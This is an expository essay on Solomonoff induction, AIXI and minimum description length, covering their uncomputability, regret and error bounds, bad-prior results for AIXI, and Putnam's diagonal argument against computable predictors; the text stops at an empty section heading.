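# Testing formal theories of induction for general intelligence: what approximations and small experiments can show

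## Inductive methods defined over all programs

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have defined several exact rules for how an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing time should do this. The best known is Solomonoff induction, which predicts data by weighing every computer program consistent with the data so far and giving shorter programs more weight. Marcus Hutter later built on it to define AIXI, an ideal agent that acts to collect reward, as an answer to how one would build general intelligence with unlimited computing power. The more recent logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit against it at bounded risk. No computer can carry out the first two as defined, and the third is far too slow to use, so anyone testing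 these ideas has to run something smaller instead.

### Predicting the next bit

In the basic prediction task, a string of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time, and before each new symbol the predictor gives a probability that it will be a 1. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses this setting because it is so general. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the hope that people can encode any real question about the future, such as whether the stock market will rise next month, as a question about the next bit of some string.

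A predictor can get its probabilities from a prior, which assigns a probability to every finite string before any data arrive. If $P(x)$ is the prior probability that the data begin with $x$, then the probability that a 1 comes after $x$ is $P(x1)/P(x)$. The remaining problem is choosing the prior. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed basing a string's prior probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can imitate any other when given a suitable program, so it is in effect a programming language. The machine used to measure program length is called the reference machine, written $U$ below.

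The length of the shortest program that prints a string and halts is the string's Kolmogorov complexity:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives three example strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 over and over, and a one-line program prints it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and one can compress it by a fixed fraction but no further.

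For prediction, Solomonoff's idea needs a slightly different sort of machine, one that reads its input in one direction and writes its output in one direction, without ever erasing a bit it has written. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where the sum runs over programs that have no superfluous bits at the end. The odd-looking weight $2^{-|p|}$ has a plain meaning. Feed the machine the results of fair coin tosses. The chance that the first tosses spell out a particular program of length $|p|$ is exactly $2^{-|p|}$, so $M(x)$ is the chance that a machine running on pure noise produces output that starts with $x$. Each extra bit of program halves the weight.

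### Ten zeros

Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. Two of the many hypotheses that fit are "all zeros" and "ten zeros, then ones". Neth compares them by writing each as a short Python program. The first needs only

```
while True: print(0)
```

and the second needs something like

```
for i in range(10): print(0)
while True: print(1)
```

At eight bits per character, the first program takes 160 bits and the second takes 392. If these were the only two programs, the odds in favor of an eleventh zero would be $2^{232}$ to 1. The full sum favors zero much less strongly because it also includes programs that copy the rest of their input to the output, and these can produce ten zeros and a one by copying only eleven bits. An eleventh zero, the simpler continuation, is still more probable.

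It wins in Python, but in a dialect where the single character Z means "print ten zeros and then ones forever", the strange hypothesis takes 8 bits, and the prior based on that dialect favors a 1 after ten zeros. Neth points out that the definition doesn't rule out such a language.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter of fixed length, so the Kolmogorov complexities of a string in two languages differ by at most a constant, however long the string. A constant of a few thousand bits is negligible for a gigabyte of data, but it outweighs everything else for a string of ten zeros. Grünwald says we learn very little from the theorem about the small samples that people meet in practice. This matters for toy experiments (tests on problems small enough that the experimenter knows their whole structure),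 because their data are short.

### Why no program computes the prior

Computing $M(x)$ exactly requires knowing, for every program, whether it ever prints $x$. Running a program can confirm that it prints $x$ but cannot, in general, show that it never will. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print $x$ later, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether it will.

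Kolmogorov complexity is also incomputable, as a short argument shows. Suppose some program could compute $K$. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a billion bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program computes $K$. The usual proof for the prior is a diagonal argument, which takes any computable predictor and constructs a computable sequence that defeats it.

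Vitanyi, Legg and Hutter (2007) call the prior's uncomputability its main drawback and conclude that it can only be approximated in practice. How good an approximation can be depends on the kind of uncomputability.

### Three levels of computability

A quantity is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any precision the user requests and then halt. For example, π is computable because a program can return its first thousand decimals, or any other number of them, correctly.

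A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to it, though the remaining error may be unknown. One example is the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that eventually halt. We can run all of these programs in parallel and add one to a counter whenever one halts. For each $n$, the counter never exceeds the true number and eventually reaches it, but there is no general way to tell whether it has done so.

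*Limit-computable* quantities are harder to estimate. A program's estimates still converge, but they may get worse along the way. One example is the share of the same halting programs that print a 1 before they stop. Each newly halted program can raise or lower that share, so a later estimate may be further from the truth than an earlier one.

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) determined how computable Solomonoff's prior and predictions are. The prior $M(x)$ is lower semicomputable, because it can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ each time some program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, which can rise or fall as the estimates of both numbers rise. Suppose the search so far gives 0.004 for the numerator and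 0.010 for the denominator, a 40% chance of a 1. If it then finds programs with a total weight of 0.006 that print $x$ followed by a 0, the denominator rises to 0.016 and the prediction drops to 25%. If it later finds programs with a total weight of 0.008 that print $x$ followed by a 1, the prediction rises to 50%. Leike and Hutter proved that the predictions are limit-computable, but that no algorithm can, in general, approximate them with estimates that only rise or only fall.

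A limit-computing program has been described as an anytime algorithm, meaning that a user can stop it at any time and read off an answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. So no program can supply what a user would most want from the method, which is a probability for the next bit with an error bar.

Some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but towards neither $M(x0)$ nor $M(x1)$, so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than one. Rescaling makes them add up to one, but the rescaled prior is only limit-computable.

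### AIXI

AIXI adds actions. In each cycle the agent does something, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the rule for choosing the action at time $t$ in one line:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m}) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

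Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $m$ is how many steps ahead the agent looks, and $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$ that takes the list of actions as input and prints what the environment sends back. AIXI considers every possible future up to $m$ steps ahead, weighs each one by the programs that reproduce the history so far and then produce that future, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

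The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the learning part, the Solomonoff prior adapted to an agent. It excludes a program as soon as the program's output disagrees with what has happened. Everything to the left is the planning part, a look-ahead search that alternates between taking a maximum, where the agent chooses, and a weighted sum, where the environment responds.

No program can compute the learning part. Planning is computable given a model of the environment, but the computation required grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and four possible responses, there are eight combinations per step and about $10^{18}$ possible futures over twenty steps. Anyone who builds a working agent from the formula has to replace both parts, and cannot tell from a poor score alone which replacement caused it.

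Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as originally defined, is not limit-computable. Veness and colleagues' description of AIXI as "only asymptotically computable" is therefore too generous for such an agent. Limit-computability fails partly because, when two actions are exactly equally good, which one has the higher estimated value can keep changing forever, so the choice between them never settles. It also fails because of how the original definition handles futures in which the environment's output stops. The agent becomes limit-computable if the definition is modified and the agent only has to come within some small margin of the best achievable value.

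The choice of reference machine also matters more here than in prediction, where the invariance theorem limits the harm from a bad choice to a constant number of extra errors on any computable deterministic sequence. No such theorem is possible for AIXI, according to Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A badly chosen machine can drastically change what the agent does.

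### Description length

Statisticians have a more modest tool from the same family. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of symbols or bits it takes to write the hypothesis down in some chosen language, which need not be a full programming language. The minimum description length principle, usually shortened to MDL, says to prefer the hypothesis $H$ that makes the sum

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

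as small as possible. The first term is the description length of the hypothesis, and the second is the number of bits needed to write down the data $D$ with the hypothesis's help.

Grünwald's lopsided string, for example, takes 10,000 bits to write out literally. Under the hypothesis "each bit is a 1 with probability 0.2", the best code uses about 0.72 bits per symbol on average, or some 7,200 bits, plus a dozen or so to state the figure 0.2, so the hypothesis saves far more bits than it takes to state. A hypothesis that listed the position of every 1 would leave nothing else to encode, but stating it would take about as many bits as it saved. By the same trade-off, a statistician fitting a curve to scattered points should prefer a cubic that fits them roughly to a high-degree polynomial that passes through every one.

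MDL, in the form above, selects a single hypothesis, whereas Solomonoff's predictor keeps every program that fits the data and averages over them. Both link code length to probability. If a predictor gave probability $p$ to the symbol that came next, encoding that symbol takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The sum of these lengths over a whole string is both the length of a code and a score for the predictor. The predictor's regret is how much higher its total is than that of a chosen reference predictor on the same data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a regret of this kind to measure the complexity of trained neural networks, with the final trained network as the reference.

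Yang and colleagues also describe MDL as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald explains that it is practical because it scales Solomonoff's approach down to a description language weak enough that a program can always find the shortest description. He acknowledges that some regular strings, probably including the digits of π, will look random in the weaker language. The choice of language also brings back arbitrariness, since a hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) takes the opposite approach and proves that there are two-part codes (codes that state the hypothesis first and then the data) as good as any other up to a constant. Such a code needs a class of models that can express any computation, which makes the shortest description uncomputable again.

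### Running a substitute

Solomonoff accepted that nobody would run his method. In a later paper that Sterkenburg quotes, he suggested it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", which real methods would try to approach. That is a reasonable role for an ideal, but researchers can only run substitutes, and it is unclear what a substitute's success or failure shows about the ideal. If an agent modelled on AIXI learns to play a simple game, the theory may explain its success, or the programmer may have picked a class of hypotheses that suited the game. If the agent fails, the search may have been too shallow, or there may have been too little data to make the effect of the choice of programming language negligible.

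## What the proofs establish, and which claims are left to test

The main evidence for Solomonoff induction is mathematical. Theorems about the method hold whether or not anyone can run it. The two most important ones have short proofs and limit how badly the method can predict.

### A bound on regret

Take a list of predictors, and write $\mu_i(x)$ for the probability that predictor $i$ gives to the string $x$. Give each predictor a positive initial weight $w(i)$, with weights that add up to at most one. The mixture of these predictors gives $x$ the probability

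$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

Solomonoff's prior is a mixture of this kind, over a class that includes every computable predictor. A predictor's total loss on a string is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to that string. Sterkenburg proves that the mixture's regret against any predictor on the list is at most $-\log_2 w(i)$. The proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\xi(x) &\ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x) \\
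-\log_2 \xi(x) &\le -\log_2 \mu_i(x) - \log_2 w(i) \\
-\log_2 \xi(x) - \big(-\log_2 \mu_i(x)\big) &\le -\log_2 w(i)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. The rest follows from taking logarithms and moving a term to the other side.

If a mixture gives 1,024 predictors equal weight, each weight is $2^{-10}$, so the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits more than the best predictor's, however long the string is. The proof assumes nothing about the source of the string, so the bound holds even if the string is chosen by an adversary who has read the mixture's code.

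In Solomonoff's case, a predictor whose shortest program has $K$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so the regret against it is at most about $K$ bits. This also limits the number of mistakes. If a deterministic program of $K$ bits generates the data, a predictor that runs this program has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most about $K$ bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most about $K$ times.

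### A bound on total error

If the source is random, even a perfect predictor has some loss, and it is more natural to ask how far the mixture's probabilities are from the true ones. At each step, take the difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability for every possible next symbol, square the differences and add them up. Veness and colleagues, adapting a proof of Hutter's, show that the expected sum of these errors over any number of steps satisfies

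$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a}\big(\mu(a \mid x_{<k}) - \xi(a \mid x_{<k})\big)^2\Big] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where $\mu$ is the true source, $x_{<k}$ is the data before step $k$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$.

This follows from the regret bound. At each step, the squared error is at most the mixture's expected extra log loss from using its own probabilities instead of the true ones. Over all the steps, these extra losses add up to the expected regret against $\mu$, which is at most $K(\mu)$ bits. The factor $\ln 2$, about 0.69, converts bits to natural-log units.

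For a source with a 100-bit program, the bound is about 69. This is a strong guarantee for a long string, since the average squared error over a million predictions is at most 0.00007.

On a different reference machine, the same source might need 1,000 more bits, which is only 125 characters of code at eight bits per character. The bound would then rise to $1{,}100 \times \ln 2$, or about 762. A single binary prediction can contribute at most 2 to the total, when the predictor is certain of one symbol and the source is certain to produce the other. Since $381 \times 2 = 762$, the predictor could be as wrong as possible on each of the first 381 steps without breaking the bound.

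On a deterministic sequence, a predictor that always assigns 50% adds one half to the squared error at each step, so the squared-error bound allows 1,524 such steps. The regret bound is stricter and allows at most 1,100, because each 50% guess adds one bit of loss and the total can't exceed 1,100 bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) make the general point in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than $m$ errors. A toy experiment with a few hundred symbols can easily end before either bound rules out guessing 50% at every step.

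### What a finite record can contradict

Sterkenburg also gives a weaker guarantee. If a computable source generates the data, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, but the result doesn't give a time by which they must be close.

Any predictor with this property would still converge if we replaced its first million predictions with nonsense, so a terrible record over a million predictions doesn't contradict the guarantee. A good record doesn't establish it either, because a second predictor could copy the first one's predictions for a million steps and then predict 0 forever. The same argument applies to an experiment of any finite length.

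Numerical bounds rule out some experimental results. If someone programs the mixture of 1,024 predictors and finds a regret of 11 bits on even one string, the code has a bug. The squared-error bound concerns an average over possible data, so one unlucky run can exceed it, but the average over a large number of runs should not. Applying the squared-error bound to Solomonoff induction requires $K(\mu)$, which no program can compute in general. But an experimenter who wrote the program that generates the data can use its length on the reference machine as an upper limit on $K(\mu)$.

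### Bad priors for AIXI

AIXI's guarantees are much weaker. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) acknowledged that stronger results would be desirable but still called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, partly because it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Three years later, Leike and Hutter published results they describe as entirely negative.

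Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. It is built around any computable policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), such as "always do nothing". One environment behaves just like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows $\pi$, but sends the agent to "hell", meaning zero reward forever, once it departs from $\pi$. The prior gives this environment a weight of $1/2$ and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, for some small $\varepsilon$. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal.

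While the agent follows $\pi$, both components predict the same observations, so experience cannot shift weight between them. After a departure, reward is possible only under the ordinary mixture. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, departing is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 0.0099, so the agent keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

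The agent can do very badly as a result. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI with this prior also gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half right on average. The agent avoids this problem if it looks only one step ahead, because threats about the future then don't affect its choices.

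Leike and Hutter calculate that a program for the ordinary machine needs at most $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, to run on the dogmatic one, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In pure prediction, 7 bits would raise the squared-error bound by about 5, which hardly matters, but the same change of machine can keep an agent's behavior fixed indefinitely.

Another construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before the environment receives them, and every scrambling has equal weight. All actions then look equally good to the agent, so its behavior depends on how the programmer breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also gives a prior under which AIXItl, Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, takes no action.

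These results don't contradict the prediction bounds, because AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the truth. The agent learns what happens when it follows $\pi$, but it never tries the alternatives and so never learns about them.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if they use different machines. There is also a reference machine for which doing nothing gets nearly the highest score.

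Pareto optimality has a different problem, which is that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any challenger that at some point acts differently, some computable environment gives full reward forever for the policy's choice at that point and nothing for any other choice. The challenger does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in every environment. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is correct, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that never does anything.

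This affects how to read some early experiments. Hutter wrote that tests on small repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma had confirmed AIXI's optimality claims, "as far as limited experiments are able to do so". For Pareto optimality, the tests could not have come out any other way.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* goes through the other candidates for a definition of optimality:

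| Criterion | Problem or result |
|---|---|
| Full reward at every step | Impossible wherever no action earns it |
| Best possible behavior in the true environment from the start | Requires knowing the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy has it |
| Highest average value under a prior | Depends on the prior |
| Near-optimal value by a stated time, with high probability | Probably impossible for so large a class of environments |
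| Value that converges to the optimum | Possible, but AIXI does not achieve it in all computable environments |
| Total shortfall in reward that grows more slowly than time | Impossible in general, because of traps |

Convergence to the optimal value is the only criterion that is achievable, not trivial and independent of the prior. Thompson sampling is one method that achieves it. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. The extra exploration prevents the prior from permanently determining how the agent acts.

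Even this criterion is questionable. An agent can meet a version of it by entering a trap where rewards are low and the best remaining policy is simple, since from then on it behaves optimally for its situation. Leike and Hutter also point out that BayesExp, another agent with such a guarantee, has to take exploratory actions that, according to its own model, are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous.

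The proofs rely on contrived machines, and they don't show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary programming language as its reference machine. A defender of AIXI can argue that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine on purpose, but then needs a definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to require short translations to and from a standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice from how easily universal machines simulate one another, and found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

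### Checking the theorems themselves

Someone who says that theory supports a learning method could mean that a theorem about it is valid, that the theorem's assumptions fit the world, that a particular approximation still has the proved property, or that the method is the right basis for general intelligence. Experiments are much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

No experiment can refute a valid theorem. If a program breaks a proved bound, the program is faulty, the assumptions don't hold in the test, or the proof is wrong. Writing a proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, is now a better check than rereading it, because a small trusted program checks every step. *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (Milovanov, February 2026) announced Lean proofs of the invariance theorem and of the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity.

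The library has grown quickly since then. Its page in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026), lists the latest release as 29 November 2026. According to Reservoir's *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, the library covers nearly all of a standard textbook on the subject, as well as Solomonoff induction. That summary does not list AIXI.

The library also covers an MDL-style predictor. After seeing data $x$, it predicts with the single computable hypothesis $Q$ that minimizes $3K(Q) - \log_2 Q(x)$. Its total squared error is finite for every computable source, as it is for Solomonoff's mixture. Milovanov published this result in 2024. The library confirms the main theorem, but it also contains a counterexample to one lemma in the printed proof and corrected versions of some of the bounds.

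Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement expresses the intended claim. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI to formalize statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which fails if the curve can rise above the rectangle. The AI kept restructuring its attempted proofs without noticing that the statements were false. A person discovered this by constructing explicit counterexamples.

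The project recommends trying a conjectured inequality on a few numbers before attempting to prove it. Such a small experiment can't prove the inequality, but a single failure would refute it.

### Assumptions about the world

The convergence theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data. No finite experiment can test this assumption, because every finite string can be computed by a program that contains a copy of it. Sterkenburg considers the assumption hard to evaluate and quotes a statistician's joke that nature, as far as he knows, doesn't share statisticians' computability restrictions. The assumption matters because for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. This can't happen on a computable sequence, where both converge to the correct next bit.

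The regret bound holds on every string, so it doesn't need the assumption, but it guarantees less. The mixture can still do badly on data where every computable predictor does badly.

Experiments can test narrower assumptions. Veness and colleagues prove their error bound for a mixture over any countable class of models, even one that leaves out the true source. In that case, the bound has an extra term for how far the class's best model is from the truth. They note that if the mixture keeps predicting badly, the class contains no good model of the environment. A poor result from a correctly programmed mixture is therefore evidence against the class of models, not the theorem.

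For agents, it often matters most whether mistakes are reversible. If an agent can always recover from its errors, and its discounting of future rewards meets some minor conditions, then convergence to the optimal value implies that its total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than time. An experimenter can check a toy world for traps, from which an agent can't recover, by looking at the rules, but people can't rule out traps in the real world this way.

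### Approximations and general intelligence

Whether an approximation keeps a proved property is partly a mathematical question, since no computable predictor can keep the guarantee for every computable source. An experiment can directly measure how well the approximation predicts the sources people care about, and toy problems suit this because the experimenter knows the right answer.

The claim that AIXI is the right basis for general intelligence is much harder to test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound on Legg and Hutter's measure, while noting that neither the agent nor the measure is computable. AIXI is the upper bound by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. People can still dispute whether the measure captures intelligence, and the bad-prior results give reason to doubt that it does, unless someone can justify a particular reference machine.

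A formal proof can't settle this either. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a partly machine-checked theory, explicitly warns that successfully checking its proofs does not establish any gain in practical performance. Valid theorems can even favor rival methods, because each theorem has its own assumptions. A theorem by Michael Timothy Bennett, for example, favors choosing the hypothesis that rules out the least, instead of the shortest one. More proofs for either method would not show which assumptions fit a given class of problems, but running both methods on the same problems could provide some evidence.

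## What is lost when an uncomputable method is approximated

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so it can only be run as a computable approximation. Sterkenburg describes the usual approach of putting finite bounds on quantities the definition leaves unbounded, especially the number of computation steps. As these bounds grow, the approximation converges to the original method. But every experiment uses finite bounds, so its results depend on how the approximation behaves before the limit.

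### Capping length and running time

Let $L$ be the greatest program length allowed and $T$ the number of steps that each program may run. The capped prior is

$$M_{L,T}(x) = \sum_{\substack{|p| \le L \\ U(p)\text{ begins with }x\text{ within }T\text{ steps}}} 2^{-|p|}$$

A program can compute this, because there are finitely many inputs to try and each run ends by step $T$, but it takes a lot of computation. With $L = 30$ and $T = 1{,}000$, there are about 2 billion inputs and up to 2 trillion steps, and each additional ten bits in $L$ multiplies the work by about a thousand.

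The estimate approaches $M(x)$ from below as the caps rise, and its error is the total weight of the programs that the caps leave out. An experimenter can bound this error from above by adding up the weight of all undecided inputs, those whose output so far agrees with $x$ but is shorter than $x$. But if that weight stays at 0.01, the experimenter can't tell whether it belongs to slow programs that may still print $x$ or to frozen ones that never will.

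Predictions are ratios of such estimates, and a larger cap can make them worse. Suppose that only three programs print the data so far and then one more bit:

| Program | Relative weight | Steps needed | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2,000 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The exact probability of a 1 is 2/7, or about 0.29. With a cap of 100 steps, only A has finished and the estimate is 0, an error of 0.29. With a cap of 10,000 steps, B has finished too and the estimate is 2/3, an error of 0.38. The larger cap allows a hundred times more computing time but gives a worse estimate, and the estimate stays wrong until C finishes. C has the most weight because it is the shortest of the three programs, but it is also the slowest.

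The length cap can leave the method unable to make a prediction. Programs of at most 30 bits can produce at most about 2 billion different outputs, while there are about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits. After a hundred coin tosses, almost certainly no program on the list prints the data, so the capped prior gives probability 0 to both continuations and the prediction is 0/0. The full prior avoids this because it includes long programs that contain the data and print it. The programmer of a capped version has to choose a fallback, such as guessing 50%.

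Someone also has to decide when to stop computing and issue a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can make this decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, with the limitations of all computable predictors, but if no program can make it, we can't really carry out the method, even though a program can approximate its predictions.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The main limitation of computable predictors comes from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a program for defining how strongly a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam’s Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out two conditions that Putnam thought an adequate method should meet. If the data follow a computable pattern, then after enough data the probability of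 the correct next symbol should rise above one half and stay there. The method should also be computable. (Putnam's own version of the second condition is weaker. It asks only for a way to compute how many confirming cases in a row would push the probability above one half.)

No predictor meets both conditions. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence one bit at a time:

1. Compute the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, given the bits written so far.
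2. If it is at least 1/2, write a 0. Otherwise, write a 1.
3. Return to the first step.

The sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the predictor and comparing a probability with 1/2. But the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it fails the first condition on this sequence, no matter how many bits it sees. If the program can only compute the probability to a chosen precision, it may be unable to tell whether the probability is exactly 1/2. The program can instead use an estimate accurate to 0.01, and then the predictor never gives the actual next bit more than 51%.

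Laplace's rule is a simple predictor to try this on. It estimates the probability of a 1 as

$$\frac{\text{ones} + 1}{\text{length} + 2}$$

where "ones" is the number of 1s so far. The construction then goes as follows:

| Data so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit written |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 3/6 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

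The alternation continues forever. After $2k$ bits there are $k$ ones, so the rule gives a 1 probability 1/2 and the construction writes a 0. The rule then gives a 1 probability $(k+1)/(2k+3)$, slightly less than 1/2, and the construction writes a 1. Most people would see the pattern in 010101… after a few symbols, but Laplace's rule never predicts it better than chance. Over the first 1,000 symbols, the rule loses about 1,005 bits. Assigning probability 1/2 to every symbol would lose 1,000 bits, and a predictor that assigned probability 1 to each symbol of the alternation would lose none.

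If we add the missing hypothesis, the construction produces a different sequence on which the predictor fails. If we give half of the prior weight to "alternate, starting with 0" and the other half to Laplace's rule, the patched predictor learns 010101… almost at once. But when we run the construction on it, its first probability of a 1 is only 1/4, so the construction writes a 1, which rules out the new hypothesis. From then on the patched predictor behaves like Laplace's rule, and the construction produces 10010101…, on which the predictor again never beats chance. We could add a hypothesis for this sequence too, or write a program that keeps adding hypotheses forever, but the result would still be a computable predictor with a diagonal sequence of its own.

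Putnam believed that a different kind of method escaped the problem. As scientists propose hypotheses over time, the method always predicts with the earliest one that fits the data. It will eventually settle on any true computable hypothesis, provided that somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and others, replies that the method's success depends entirely on this condition. If a fixed program supplies the hypotheses, the diagonal argument applies as before. If they come from an outside source, such as human creativity, a Bayesian mixture could use the same source and do just as well.

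### A small average gap can hide a large error

Putnam's argument finds one sequence on which a given approximation fails, but it doesn't measure the damage elsewhere. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, do so for predictors that are close to the ideal on average. Let $\xi$ be the ideal mixture over all computable sources and $\rho$ the predictor that someone actually uses. Li and Teng assume that

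$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \xi}\left[\log_2 \frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right] \le \eta$$

So $\rho$ loses at most $\eta$ bits more than the mixture on average when the data come from the mixture itself, that is, from a source picked at random according to its prior weight.

If we also average the squared error in this way, replacing $\xi$ with $\rho$ adds at most $\eta \ln 2$, which is as good as anyone could hope for. The bound for a single source with prior weight $w$ is much worse:

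$$\text{total squared error} \le 1.10\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The ideal mixture's bound has only a term like the first. The second term divides the gap by the prior weight, which multiplies the gap by about $2^K$ for a source with a program of $K$ bits.

Li and Teng show that this isn't just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the mixture gives probability $q$ to some opening stretch of a deterministic sequence, and an approximation replaces the next $N$ predictions along that sequence with 50%. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only on data that begin with that opening, so the average added loss is at most $qN$ bits. On the sequence itself, all $N$ replacements apply, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error. With $q = 2^{-20}$ and a limit of $\eta = 0.01$ on the average added loss, the approximation can make 10,485 of these bad predictions, which add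 more than 5,200 to the error. The ideal mixture's total error on a sequence with a weight of $2^{-20}$ is at most 14. Errors of this order, growing with $2^K$, are possible for infinitely many sources.

The choice of reference machine also matters more under approximation. If translating between two machines takes at most $c$ bits, then when a predictor is trained for one and tested on problems drawn from the other's prior, its gap can grow by a factor of up to about $4^c$, or about a million for ten bits. For the exact mixture, ten extra bits add 7 to the error bound.

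Combining these results with Putnam's argument shows that the bounds apply to a computable predictor only up to some chosen length of data. The bound for a single source assumes that the gap stays below $\eta$ however long the data. A predictor that met this condition would have a finite total error on every computable sequence. But a computable predictor's squared error grows by at least 1/2 at every step of its diagonal sequence, so its total error there is infinite. Every computable predictor's gap from the ideal therefore grows without limit.

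The growth may be too slow to notice. Its rate depends on the prior weight of the diagonal sequence, whose program normally contains a copy of the predictor's code. For a predictor with 1,000 bits of code, that weight could be roughly $2^{-1000}$, so an experimenter who averaged results over problems sampled from the prior would not notice the growth. But toy experiments usually test a few problems chosen because they look interesting. If the family those problems come from has a thousandth of the prior weight, Li and Teng's bound allows the gap on that family to be a thousand times the average gap over the prior. A predictor can therefore score well on average over sampled problems and still score badly on a hand-picked one.

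### Neth's dilemma

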